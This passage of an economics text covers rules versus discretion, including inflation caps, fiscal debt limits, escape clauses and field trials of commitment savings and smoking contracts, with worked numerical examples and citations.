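The penalty is useful here because the later self does not mind having no savings left. If she dreaded it, as a saver with logarithmic W would, the rule could offer the emergency option without a penalty, and she would leave it alone in ordinary times because it would take too much of her savings. Amador and colleagues described assuming a largest shock as equivalent to assuming that she always keeps something for later, even under full discretion. But in this example there is a largest shock, and she still keeps nothing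 under full discretion.

Much of the original result still holds after the correction. Everyone above some level of need still gets the same treatment, and in settings like the logarithmic one, a minimum still provides it. But "always set a minimum" is too strong as a general theorem, because the best treatment for this group may include a fine. In the example, the fine adds only 0.5 to a value of 136, so whoever writes the rule might reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify the unpleasantness of a fine.

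### A cap on inflation

A central bank's rule also affects what the public expects. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) asked how much freedom to give a bank that has private information about the economy and is tempted to create surprise inflation. They concluded that society should legislate a cap on inflation, and that the cap should leave less discretion when the time inconsistency is more severe.

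Their main example uses a loss of

(U + pᵉ − p)² + (p − θ)²,

where p is inflation and pᵉ is expected inflation, as before. U is the normal rate of unemployment, so the first bracket is actual unemployment, which falls when inflation exceeds expectations. θ is the inflation rate that would be best if unemployment could be ignored. It averages zero, and only the bank sees it. Under discretion the bank chooses p = (U + pᵉ + θ)/2, and average inflation is U. The best state-contingent rule, which nobody can enforce, is p = θ/2. U therefore measures the inflation bias.

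Athey and colleagues solve this example in the 2004 working-paper version. If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, their solution gives the following:

- With U = 0 there is no temptation, and the bank needs no cap.
- With U = 3/8 the best cap is 0.25, and it binds half the time. The expected loss is 0.375, against 0.448 under discretion and 0.474 if the bank must keep inflation at zero.
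- With U = 1 or more the best cap is zero and it always binds, so the bank has no discretion.

The cap also works through expectations here, which it could not do for the saver. With U = 3/8, it reduces average inflation from 0.375 to 0.125. Because people then expect less inflation, the bank's preferred inflation rate falls by 0.125 in every state, including those in which it is free to choose. So a cap that seems to do nothing in an ordinary year may still improve the outcome.

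This answer is surprisingly simple, given that the bank sets policy year after year. Athey and colleagues prove that, under a fairly standard condition on how θ is distributed, more complicated arrangements don't help. Society could, for example, discourage false claims by letting the bank have high inflation this year in return for a tighter limit next year. Matthew Canzoneri, who studied the private-information problem in 1985, had expected the best arrangement to be complicated.

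This is because the bank cares about the same things as the public. An employer who docks a worker's pay keeps the money, but when society punishes a well-meaning central bank with bad policy next year, the public suffers too and nobody gains. The punishment is therefore another form of money burning. It can still be worthwhile if the condition fails, as in cases Athey and colleagues construct where values of θ above some point suddenly become much rarer.

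The law can set different caps for situations everyone can see, such as a jump in energy prices. Discretion is only for responding to what the bank knows and others do not. In the model, a bank with no special knowledge should have no discretion, apart from provisions for rare emergencies. Athey and colleagues note that this conflicts with believing both that central banks in rich countries have little special knowledge and that they should have a lot of freedom. The first belief is open to dispute, and the paper cites work by Christina and David Romer as possible evidence that the Federal Reserve does know things others don't.

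The simple cap may no longer be best if firms consider future inflation when they set prices, as they do in the account of stabilisation bias. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2014) study that case in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*. They find that an inflation target that depends on past events can do as well as the best possible arrangement, and that the bank keeps some discretion in the long run.

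### When shocks persist

Recessions and wars usually last more than a year, so this year's shock to a government's budget is some guide to next year's. The analysis so far has assumed that it isn't. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, worked out what changes when shocks persist. The question matters in practice because, by their count, 80 countries had rules limiting government borrowing or spending in 2009, up from 7 in 1990.

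In one model, a government learns each year whether its need to spend is low or high, but outsiders cannot verify this. Before learning the need, the government wants what is best for society, but afterwards it gives extra weight to spending now. When shocks are independent from year to year, the best rule is a limit on debt, and the government would choose the same limit each year if it could start afresh. When shocks persist, the best long-term rule punishes high spending this year with rules that are too lax next year.

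A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the need is 2 or 3, there is a 70 per cent chance that next year's need will match this year's, and next year's rule will fix spending at a single level. The loss is the squared gap between spending and need. After a year of high need, next year's need averages 2.7, which is therefore the best level of spending. Raising spending to 2.8 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss.

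A government that had a low need and pretended it was high expects an average need of 2.3. Moving to the laxer rule raises its loss from missing the average from 0.16 to 0.25. This increase of 0.09 is nine times the increase for the honest government. If shocks were independent, both governments would expect an average need of 2.5, and a slightly laxer rule would raise their losses equally. It would then not deter lying, just as future punishments failed to help with the central bank.

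The resulting rule depends on history. In Halac and Yared's model, a year of low need restores discipline completely, while a run of high-need years produces alternating periods of looser and tighter policy. A government can implement the rule with two debt limits, one for normal times and a higher one for times of need. Both limits depend on how long it has been since times were normal.

The long-term rule is better when judged from the start, but if the government must follow it indefinitely, the lax periods may add so much debt that public spending eventually approaches zero. In one of Halac and Yared's simulations, this happens to a government with β = 0.3, while a more biased government, with β = 0.1, builds up assets instead. The threat of bad rules next year has little effect on a government that barely cares about next year, so the best rule for it uses that threat less. Halac and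 Yared also find that the long-term rule is only slightly better than a limit reset each year in their simulations.

Another reason for caution is that when the lax year arrives, the government and everyone else would prefer to tighten the rule, because the threat has already had its effect. A threat to be too lenient therefore needs as much commitment as a threat to be too strict. Halac and Yared note that real fiscal rules often bind for the current year but can be renegotiated for the next. A government in that position can use only the simpler rule, a debt limit that depends on its current debt and last year's shock. That rule gives up some benefit, but nobody has an incentive to rewrite it, and it looks like the more realistic model for most governments.

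### What the author has to know

All these rules require the rule's author to know how biased the decision-maker will be. In the cap example, suppose the author expects a bias of 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the bias turns out to be 0.4. The loss is 0.102, which is worse than the rigid rule's 0.083. If the author makes the opposite mistake and sets the cap at 0.6 for someone whose bias is 0.1, the loss is 0.027, compared with 0.01 if the person had been trusted with full discretion.

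If the rule's author thinks the two biases are equally likely, the cap should be about 0.71. This is stricter than the 0.75 cap that would suit the average bias, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. Amador and colleagues extend their model to savers whose temptation varies in this way, but the rule's author still has to know how likely each bias is.

The rule's author also has to know what range of shocks to expect. Suppose that b is 0.1 and that one time in a hundred the state is 3, which the author did not consider. With a cap of 0.9, the error in that state is 2.1, and the average loss rises to about 0.053, five times the loss under discretion. If the author had known that the state could be 3, the rule could also have permitted an action of 3.1. Nobody would misuse this option when the state is below 1, because 3.1 is much too high even for someone with the bias. The damage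 comes from the author's failure to foresee the extreme state, since allowing for it would have added almost nothing to the average loss.

The likelihood of very large shocks can affect which rule is best, even when the rule-maker knows that likelihood exactly. Amador and colleagues consider shocks with no upper limit, where the chance of a shock larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. With β = 0.8, the best rule fixes saving completely if α is 5 or more and imposes no limit at all if α is below 5. Few rule-makers could estimate α well enough to be sure which side of 5 it is on, because the evidence would have to come from very rare events.

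Athey and colleagues say that their model leaves out events that are unforeseen and impossible to quantify, and suggest that a real rule might need an escape clause for them. The case for such a clause is stronger if the enforcer can check the decision-maker's information cheaply enough. Halac and Yared show in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that the best rule is then a threshold that the decision-maker can exceed by asking for a check.

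Finally, the models assume that the decision-maker cannot break the rule, at least within the current period. Halac and Yared show that a sufficiently patient society could sustain their long-term rule without outside enforcement if any breach meant abandoning fiscal rules for good. But governments have broken their fiscal rules without abandoning them for good, as France and Germany did in 2003.

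## What experiments show about personal commitment devices

The saver in the savings model did best by putting part of her money into an account she could not open early. Banks in the Philippines have offered customers accounts like this, and economists working with the banks chose at random who would get the offer. They did this because people who volunteer for a commitment device may want to save, or to stop smoking, more than others do, and some would have succeeded without it. The fairest comparison is between everyone who got the offer, including those who refused it, and a similar group who did not get it. If few people accept, the difference between the groups will be small even when the device helps its users a lot.

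### A savings account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, studied 1,777 current and former clients of the Green Bank of Caraga, on the island of Mindanao. The bank offered 710 of them a new account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, but 202 people (28 per cent) still opened it. A second group got only a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a control group got nothing.

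After twelve months, average balances had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. That is a large gain for people who had started with about 500 pesos, but the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. The gain over the group that got only a visit was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the share of people who increased their savings, a measure that a few big savers can't dominate. The offer raised that share by about 10 percentage points compared with the control group and by nearly 6 points compared with the group that got only a visit.

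About half of the new accounts never received a deposit after the opening one, which was usually 100 pesos. The account restricted withdrawals but did not require further deposits. Of the 62 clients who chose a savings target, six reached it within the year. People who reached the end of their commitment seem to have liked the account. All six clients who met their target put their money into a new locked account, and the savings stayed in 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the change in saving was lasting, though they followed clients for only a year.

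### A deposit that smokers could lose

The same bank later offered a harsher contract to smokers. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) recruited 2,000 smokers on the streets of Mindanao, and the bank offered 781 of them an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. A bank employee visited most clients every week to collect deposits. At the end of the six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise, the bank gave it to charity.

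Only 83 people (11 per cent) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos each on average, which was roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposit at stake. Giné and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the share who passed by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on how they treat people who did not take the test. This is about a third more quitters than there would otherwise have been, and it lasted six months beyond the end of the contract. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

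The contract alone seems unlikely to have done this. In the largest wave of the trial, 11.5 per cent of the 515 people who got the offer passed the later test, against 8.5 per cent of the control group, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker. That is about 15 extra quitters. But only 49 of the 515 had signed, and only nine of those passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, at least six of the extra quitters had turned it down. Some of the effect may be due to chance. Giné and colleagues also suggest that knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more possible.

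*CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, J-PAL's summary of the trial, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the deposit collectors' frequent visits.

Of those who signed, 66 per cent failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They had saved 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had saved 1,080. Perhaps the people who failed had too little at stake, but they may also have stopped depositing because they were still smoking and expected to lose the money. The trial can't separate these explanations, because clients chose how much to deposit.

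### Workers who put their pay at risk

The most successful device was a contract that workers in standard economic models would reject. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) ran a data-entry office in Mysore, India, where workers earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly. On some days, workers could choose a target. If they reached it, they earned the usual rate, but if they fell short, they earned half that rate for all their work that day. The target could only reduce their pay, and they could avoid the risk by choosing a target of zero.

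Over eight months, the 102 workers chose a positive target on 36 per cent of the days when they were present and had the option. Having the option raised output by an average of 2 per cent, whether or not the worker used it. That implies a rise of about 6 per cent for workers who accepted a target, the same as they would have produced in response to an 18 per cent increase in the piece rate. They missed their chosen targets 2.6 per cent of the time, and Kaur and colleagues estimate that they would have missed them about 9 per cent of the time without the penalty.

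Demand for the penalty contract came largely from the workers who needed it. Kaur and colleagues assigned paydays at random and found that workers produced 8 per cent more on paydays than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. We would expect this from people who put too little weight on a reward several days away. Many workers tried the penalty contract early on, but after two months, those whose output rose most on paydays were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to choose it.

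One result does not fit present bias, which implies that workers should choose the penalty more often the evening before, when the effort is still in the future, than on the morning itself. They chose it about equally often. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers learned in the morning how slow the network was and how long their commute had taken, which made a target less risky. On days when there was little such uncertainty, workers did choose targets more often the evening before. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the data.

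### When savers chose their own penalties

The experimenters set the penalty in the Mysore office, but *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) describes a trial in which bank clients chose their own. The trial covered 913 people living near two branches of another Mindanao bank. Marketers helped them plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and offered everyone a free ordinary savings account. Half could then make their plan binding by agreeing to pay in a fixed amount every week or two. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank would close the account, give the penalty to charity and return the rest. Clients could choose any penalty of at least 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals.

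Of the people who heard this offer, 27 per cent opened an account. When their expenses came due, about four months later on average, the offer had raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos, after subtracting penalties. A quarter of the sample was instead offered the locked account from the earlier trial. That offer raised savings by 148 pesos. Requiring regular deposits therefore worked much better than restricting withdrawals, as the case for a minimum level of saving would suggest.

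But 55 per cent of the clients who took the instalment account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of them defaulted right after the opening deposit, so they paid for a commitment that never got them to save. Most of the clients who didn't default completed their plans. The average gain therefore came from a minority of clients, and most were probably worse off than if they had never been offered the account.

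Bad luck seems unlikely to explain most of the defaults. Defaulting can be a sensible response to news such as losing a job, but bad luck should strike throughout the four months, and most of the defaults came in the first few weeks. The bank also let clients out without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a natural disaster, and nobody used this provision. John acknowledges that people can benefit from trying even if they miss their goal. That is a reasonable defence of the smoking contract, where several clients who failed said they had cut down, but it is less convincing for someone who stopped saving after one deposit.

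Paying in advance can fail in a similar way. In a trial by Bai and colleagues, which John includes in a comparison of commitment devices, people in India could prepay for preventive doctor's visits for high blood pressure. About 14 per cent did so, but only 34 per cent of those attended even one visit. The rest had spent 90 to 135 rupees on care they never received. Prepayment makes the visit free on the day but adds no new penalty for staying at home, so it may not be enough if the obstacle is the journey or the wait.

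### Why people choose penalties that are too weak

John argues that the people most likely to be harmed are those between the sophisticated and the naive, who know they have a problem but underestimate it.

In the earlier example, a task costs 4 today and yields 6 tomorrow, so a planner with β = 0.5 needs an immediate penalty of more than 1 to do it. If she thinks her β is 0.6, she expects to value the 6 at 3.6 and concludes that a penalty slightly above 0.4 will be enough. When the day comes, doing the task is worth −1 to her and paying the penalty is worth about −0.4, so she skips the task and pays. Without the contract she would still have skipped the task, but she would not have paid a penalty.

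A fully naive planner doesn't sign the contract, so she never pays a penalty. In this example, the contract is dangerous for people who estimate β between 0.5 and two-thirds, because those with higher estimates think they need no help. A planner who estimates 0.51 is nearly right, but she chooses a penalty of about 0.94, which still fails, and she loses more than the planner who estimated 0.6.

The savers' choices fit this explanation. Eighty per cent of them chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. For smaller goals this was 150 pesos, so abandoning a plan that ran for months cost the same as the median weekly instalment.

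John also tried to measure how well people knew themselves. The survey identified people with present bias by asking respondents to choose between money sooner and money later. It then asked respondents to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. A larger gap between the two numbers suggested that they expected more trouble with temptation. Among people with present bias, those with a larger gap were less likely to open the instalment account, but those who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

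This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Only about 17 per cent of the group that got the offer showed present bias in the survey. If they signed up at the same rate as everyone else, about 20 of them opened an account, which is too few for us to learn much about who defaults. Present bias in choices about money was also unrelated to the temptation people reported with the vouchers, so one or both of the measures may be poor. The timing of the defaults and the small penalties are better evidence that people misjudged the contract.

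### Why few people sign, and whether they mean it

In most of these trials, the majority of people refused the device. Some had no self-control problem or did not think they had one, but refusing can also be the right choice for someone who understands her problem perfectly.

Suppose the planner has a 40 per cent chance of being too ill to do the task, and owes the penalty even then. Doing the task is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so a contract that works gives her an average gain of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 before any penalties. With β = 0.5, the penalty has to be about 1. Its expected cost when she is ill is 0.4, so she signs. With β = 0.1, the penalty has to be about 3.4, at an expected cost of 1.36, so she refuses. Someone whose β is 0.1 but who thinks it is 0.5 will sign for a penalty of 1 and pay it every time. People with a severe bias therefore refuse the contract if they know about the bias and sign if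 they don't. John cites a 2015 paper by Laibson for the related point that people may choose badly because they are too confident about their income, their attention or the chance of a shock.

Agreeing to a device is therefore not good evidence of needing it, and may not even be good evidence of wanting it, especially when a marketer offers it in person. In John's trial, 159 people signed the instalment contract during the marketer's visit, but 45 of them had not made the opening deposit when the marketer returned for it a week later. At the end, marketers invited clients to order the account again, and John interprets the response as a sign that many had taken the first one by mistake.

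Smokers may also have been attracted partly by the personal contact. About 12 per cent of those who could have a weekly visit from a deposit collector signed the contract, compared with 4 per cent of those who had to go to the bank themselves. Some may have liked the convenience, and others may have wanted somebody to check on them. Locked accounts can also attract people because they protect money from relatives as well as from the saver's own later spending.

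Survey answers don't establish who needs a device either. Ashraf and colleagues found that women whose answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, though this estimate was also imprecise. The difference for men was about 5 points and could have been chance. In the Mysore office, workers' answers to ordinary questions about money now or later were poor predictors of who would choose a target. Their behavior as payday approached predicted this much better.

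A better test is to make people pay for the restriction. In one trial that John compares, Schilbach offered people payments that depended on passing an alcohol test. Of those offered, 49 per cent chose these payments when doing so cost nothing, and 32 per cent still chose them when they had to give something up. In a laboratory experiment by Toussaert, 38 per cent of participants blocked their access to a tempting story during a dull task when this was free, and 26 per cent when it was costly. Politeness probably explains some of the demand for commitment, but is unlikely to explain why a quarter or a third of people would pay for it.

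| Device | Take-up | Share of takers who followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work target, India | 36% of days | 97% met the target | Half the day's pay |
| Pledge to keep going to the gym | 12% | 63% never missed 14 days in a row | $58 on average |
| Payments for sobriety | 32–49% | 63% passed the test | 30–60 rupees a day |
| Locked savings account, first trial | 28% | 50% made another deposit | Savings stay locked |
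| Instalment savings plan | 27% | 45% finished the plan | 150–300 pesos |
| Smoking deposit | 11% | 34% passed the test | The deposit |
| Prepaid doctor's visits, India | 14% | 34% attended at least once | 90–135 rupees |
| Commercial bets on losing weight | Not known | 20% won | $143 on average |

These figures come mostly from John's comparison and use different measures of success, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, often well under half of the people who accept a device follow through. The weight-loss bets also show that a large sum of money is not always enough. The penalty has to be larger than the temptation, and $143 may be small compared with months of dieting.

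### How strong to make the device

Penalties can also change behaviour without making people better off. Kaur and colleagues sometimes imposed targets on workers. The higher imposed targets raised output by 4 to 6 per cent, more than the option to choose a target did. But workers missed these targets 11 to 14 per cent of the time and lost half their pay for the day when they did, so their earnings did not rise significantly. When workers chose their own targets, they picked ones they could nearly always reach, so they seldom lost pay, and the option raised their earnings when they had it the evening before.

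The office had other advantages over the savings trial. Workers had spent two days under the penalty contract and taken a quiz on how it worked before they could choose. They could see the result of each choice within a day and choose differently next time. A saver who signs a four-month contract learns much less from each attempt, and usually finds out that the penalty was too small only after paying it.

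Laboratory results on deadlines are mixed too. Bisin and Hyndman let some participants impose deadlines on themselves for paid tasks. With one task, 57 per cent of this group finished on time, compared with 46 per cent of a control group that could not set deadlines. With three tasks, the group that could set deadlines did worse, with 37 per cent finishing on time compared with 47 per cent of the control group.

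People who are unsure how biased they will be should usually choose a larger penalty than their best guess suggests, or none at all. Suppose the planner thinks her β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, and there is a 10 per cent chance that illness will stop her. A penalty just over 1 works in both cases and is worth about 1.7 to her on average, after allowing for illness. A penalty just over 0.4 works only if her β is 0.6, and is worth about 0.7. She pays an unnecessarily large penalty only if she is ill, but if the penalty is too small, she may skip the task and have to pay as well.

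A bank that offers such contracts can help by setting a minimum penalty, but only if the minimum is high enough. If the planner has β = 0.5 and thinks it is 0.6, a minimum of 1.1 makes the contract work for her. A minimum of 0.8 doubles her loss, unless it deters her from signing. The bank in John's trial set a minimum of 150 pesos, which was probably in the harmful range for more than half of its clients.

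## Escape clauses and the cost of revising a rule

The savers and smokers in the field trials signed contracts with penalties they hoped never to pay. A rule-maker can also set a penalty that it expects the decision-maker to pay occasionally, because breaking the rule is sometimes right. An *escape clause* allows departure from a rule under stated conditions or at a stated cost. The decision-maker has full discretion if departure costs nothing, and the rule is rigid if departure costs more than anyone would ever pay.

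### A fixed price for breaking the rule

Suppose that in the inflation model the rule requires zero inflation, but the government can override it by paying a fixed cost c. At zero inflation, output falls short of its target by k + pᵉ − e, so keeping the rule gives a loss of L(k + pᵉ − e)². If the government overrides, it chooses inflation as it would under discretion, and the loss falls to L(k + pᵉ − e)²/(1 + L). It therefore overrides when the difference between the two is greater than the cost:

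L²(k + pᵉ − e)²/(1 + L) > c.

With L = k = 1, c = 4.5 and expected inflation of zero, the government overrides the rule after a shock below −2 or above 4 and keeps it after any shock in between.

The triggers are lopsided because the government is tempted to push output above normal. If k were zero, it would override the rule after a shock below −3 or above 3. With the temptation, a slump of 2.5 is enough to make it break the rule, while a boom of 3.5 is not. A clause that looks neutral will therefore be used more often in slumps, and people will come to expect some inflation.

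The clause can still be worth having. Suppose the shock is −3 one year in ten, +3 one year in ten, and zero otherwise. The government overrides the rule in the slump but not in the boom, and people expect inflation to average about 0.21. The expected loss with the clause is about 2.4, compared with 2.8 under the rigid rule, 2.9 under discretion and 1.9 under the best state-contingent rule, which nobody can enforce.

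That comparison leaves out the cost of overriding the rule. If only the policymaker bears it, as could happen with a loss of political standing, the comparison doesn't change. If society also bears the 4.5, one year in ten, the expected loss rises to about 2.83 and the rigid rule is slightly better. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, argued that the penalty has to hurt the policymaker without hurting everyone else, such as a salary cut that goes back into the government budget.

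### A threat that the central bank can see coming

The best-known version of this idea is in Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does, but can dismiss the banker at a cost. In ordinary times the government leaves the banker alone. When an extreme shock would make dismissal worth its cost, the banker foresees this and changes policy enough to avoid being dismissed.

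Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, shows that in a simplified version where the banker cares only about inflation, the banker allows just enough inflation to make the government indifferent between overriding and holding back. With the numbers above and expected inflation of zero, a government facing a shock of −3 would like inflation of 2. If the banker offers 0.5, overriding would reduce the loss by exactly 4.5, so the government does not override. At a shock of −5, the government wants 3 and the banker offers 1.5.

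This arrangement has two advantages over a rule that the government breaks itself. The bank responds gradually once the shock passes the trigger, and nobody incurs the cost, so it doesn't matter who would bear it. But this depends on the bank knowing exactly what the government wants. Geraats notes that the government could override it if the bank were unsure.

Mihov and Sibert (2002) give two real examples of escape clauses in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". They doubt that such powers work as well as Lohmann's model suggests, because the government has to precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overriding. People also have to believe that the government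 will step in during a disaster and stay out otherwise. Since nobody can define extreme circumstances exactly, an opportunistic government may claim them when times are merely bad.

Governments may also set the cost too low to begin with, since the policymakers who choose it are often the ones who would bear it. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) points out that a stronger commitment is costlier to break, which is a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

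### When the clause invites the crisis

The trigger also depends on what people expect. If expected inflation rises from 0 to 0.5, the lower trigger moves from −2 to −1.5. The government then breaks the rule after a milder slump, because workers have built higher inflation into their wages and keeping prices stable would reduce output more. It will therefore break the rule more often, so people were right to expect more inflation. Obstfeld's paper is about how strong this feedback can become.

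The example with shocks of −3, 0 and +3 shows the danger if the cost of overriding is 1.5 instead of 4.5. People's expectations can then settle in either of two places:

- People expect average inflation of about 0.11. The government keeps the rule in ordinary years and overrides it after either kind of shock. The expected loss is about 2.0, close to the best possible.
- People expect average inflation of about 1.09. Keeping the rule in an ordinary year would now be so painful that the government overrides it, and it keeps the rule only in the boom. The expected loss is about 3.1, which is worse than the rigid rule and worse than full discretion.

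Both cases have the same override cost, shocks and government aims. They differ only in people's expectations, which turn out to be correct in each case. A cost of 4.5 rules out the bad outcome because even a government facing high expected inflation won't override the rule at that cost in an ordinary year. It also makes the government ignore the boom, which is why the loss was 2.4 instead of 2.0. Whoever sets the cost may reasonably accept the higher loss to avoid relying on people's expectations.

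Obstfeld studied a government that fixes its exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost. Devaluation raises prices and lets firms hire more, so it stands in for inflation. In each of four cases, he chose the cost that would produce the best outcome if people expected that outcome. In the table, each loss is expressed as the increase in the typical shock that would leave a government with perfect commitment equally badly off.

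| Temptation k | Weight on employment L | Best outcome | Other possible outcomes | Permanently fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 1 | 26% | None | 41% |
| 0.0075 | 9 | 137% | 150% | 216% |
| 0.015 | 9 | 190% | 265% | 216% |
| 0.015 | 3 | 87% | 240%, 329% | 100% |

The escape clause works as intended when there is little temptation and the weight on employment is modest. In the third row, it improves on the fixed rate only if people expect the better outcome. In the last row, the gain from the clause is small and the possible harm is very large, even though the government cares less about employment than in the third row, which ought to make it more trustworthy. In the worst outcome for the last row, the government devalues almost every time, as people expect.

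A government can suffer from these expectations for years without devaluing. If workers think a devaluation is likely, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment stays high for as long as the government holds the rate. In 1991 Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well. Unemployment there was 12 per cent in 1989, and labour costs were rising more than twice as fast as the European average. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt was part of the explanation. The lira was forced out of Europe's system of fixed rates in 1992, and Obstfeld later argued that crises like the system's collapse in 1992–93 can occur simply because markets expect them.

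Obstfeld's examples show that an escape clause can be unsafe even with the right penalty for breaking the rule. In practice nobody knows the right penalty, which he thought made escape clauses look worse. The examples don't show how common the bad outcomes are, because he chose the distribution of shocks for convenience and left out reputation, which might help a government keep to the rule.

### Where the cost comes from

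So far c has been a number that somebody chooses. But a government that creates a rule can usually abolish it, so something has to make abolition costly. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that the cost comes from an audience that can see the breach and punish it. Voters may turn against the government, wage-setters may demand more, and investors may move their money abroad. She contrasts a man asking a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple saying yes in front of a priest and their relatives. The couple's promise is harder to break because many people heard it and agree on what it was.

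On this account, the choice of rule also determines who will notice if the government breaks it. Voters notice a devaluation or the sacking of a central banker because both are front-page news. Few voters know what a money supply target is, so only specialists would notice a missed one. Voters can impose a heavier penalty, but they can't distinguish many kinds of excuse, and millions of people can't easily agree on a complicated one. Specialists can tell a justified departure from an opportunistic one, but may have less power to punish the government.

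The penalty for departing from a rule seems hard to keep fixed. A government may face almost no penalty if it has a good excuse that its audience understands, which is useful if the excuse is true. But it may face the full penalty if its excuse is equally good and only specialists understand it.

### When governments should break their rules

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) again studies a government that overspends and has private information about its needs. In Halac and Yared's earlier work, the government could not break the rule within the year. Here it can borrow as much as it likes, and society can only threaten a penalty. The penalty has a maximum size and hurts society as well as the government, as higher interest rates on public debt do.

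Under fairly standard conditions on the shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for breaking it. A government with low spending needs borrows what it wants, one with higher needs borrows up to the limit, and one with very high needs may break the limit and accept the penalty. Because the penalty also hurts society, society does better with either no penalty or the largest one, which keeps as many governments as possible within the limit, than with anything in between. If the penalty hurt only the government, society would prefer to vary it, and could achieve the ideal result with a wide enough range of penalties.

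For example, suppose the right level of spending is 0 in ordinary years and 4 in an emergency, which happens one year in ten. The government always wants to spend 1 more than the right level. Society's loss is the squared gap between actual spending and the right level, and the government's loss is the squared gap between actual spending and the level it prefers. The only available penalty adds 1 to each loss.

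A limit of 4 is loose enough that the government never breaks it. It spends 1 in ordinary years and 4 in an emergency, for an average loss of 0.9. A limit of 0 is barely enforceable in ordinary years, and in an emergency the government breaks it, spends 5 and takes the penalty, at a loss to society of 2. The average loss is only 0.2, so the limit of 0 is much better even though the government sometimes breaks it. The looser limit becomes better when emergencies happen more than one year in three.

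Halac and Yared prove the general version of this result. The best rule is breached only if the available penalties are weak and the shocks that cause breaches are fairly unlikely. They also find that a country should tighten its limit when its enforcement improves and loosen it when it expects greater needs. They suggest reading their rule as an escape clause that brings costs later, and give the Swiss debt brake as an example.

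An informal penalty may do lasting damage to the rule. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and Halac and Yared report that the next administration kept ignoring it. In their model, society can commit to a schedule of penalties, but in practice a rule may be weaker after a justified breach than it was before.

### Ways to make revision costly

Besides charging a penalty, a rule-maker can require a decision-maker to follow a procedure before departing from the rule. Procedures differ in how well they keep the decision-maker from giving in to temptation and in how easily they let people correct an honest error, such as a badly designed rule or one that did not anticipate an event.

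| Procedure | Against temptation | Against honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable trigger | Strong, if the decision-maker can't influence the measurement | Helps only with events the author foresaw |
| Outside certification | Strong, if the certifier doesn't share the temptation | Can deal with surprises, but takes time and the certifier may be wrong |
| Supermajority | Restrains one faction, but not a temptation that everyone shares | A minority can block a correction |
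| Waiting period | Strong, if the gain comes from acting at once | Cheap for a lasting mistake, expensive in an emergency |
| Expiry date on the departure | Limits each departure, though renewal can become routine | Ends a mistaken departure without a new decision |
| Public reasons | Depends on whether the audience can judge them | Makes mistakes easier to find and fix later |

Requiring a supermajority to change the rule is a poor defence against surprise inflation in the inflation model. Once wages are set, every household would gain from surprise inflation, so the vote for it could be unanimous. The requirement is more useful when one party wants to spend before an election and the others don't. However, it also lets members whose votes are needed to reach the supermajority demand something in return, even when everyone agrees that the rule needs to change.

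A waiting period works well against present bias. The planner with the unpleasant task wants to cancel only when the day arrives, so if she has to cancel a day ahead, she keeps the plan. But she then has to do the task even if she wakes up ill. This problem is worse in the inflation model. If a policy change takes effect only after everyone has renegotiated their wages, the government can't surprise anybody, so the temptation disappears. But a response to a shock also works by surprising people whose wages are fixed, so the delay removes the whole benefit of flexibility. Waiting periods are therefore better for correcting a rule's permanent terms than for suspending it in a crisis.

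If a rule expires unless somebody renews it, an outdated rule is easy to drop, but a good one is also easy to lose when temptation is strong on the renewal date. An expiry date on a departure from the rule instead requires those who want to continue the departure to win the argument again.

Public reasons help only if somebody can check them, since a central bank that misreports a shock can also justify its policy with the false report. Openness can also weaken whoever is defending the rule. Geraats finds that a central bank without legal independence may resist political pressure better if the government can't see the shocks the bank is responding to, because the government can then less easily tell whether the bank's policy is too strict. She suggests that countries secure the bank's independence before insisting on openness about economic information.

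### Germany's debt brake

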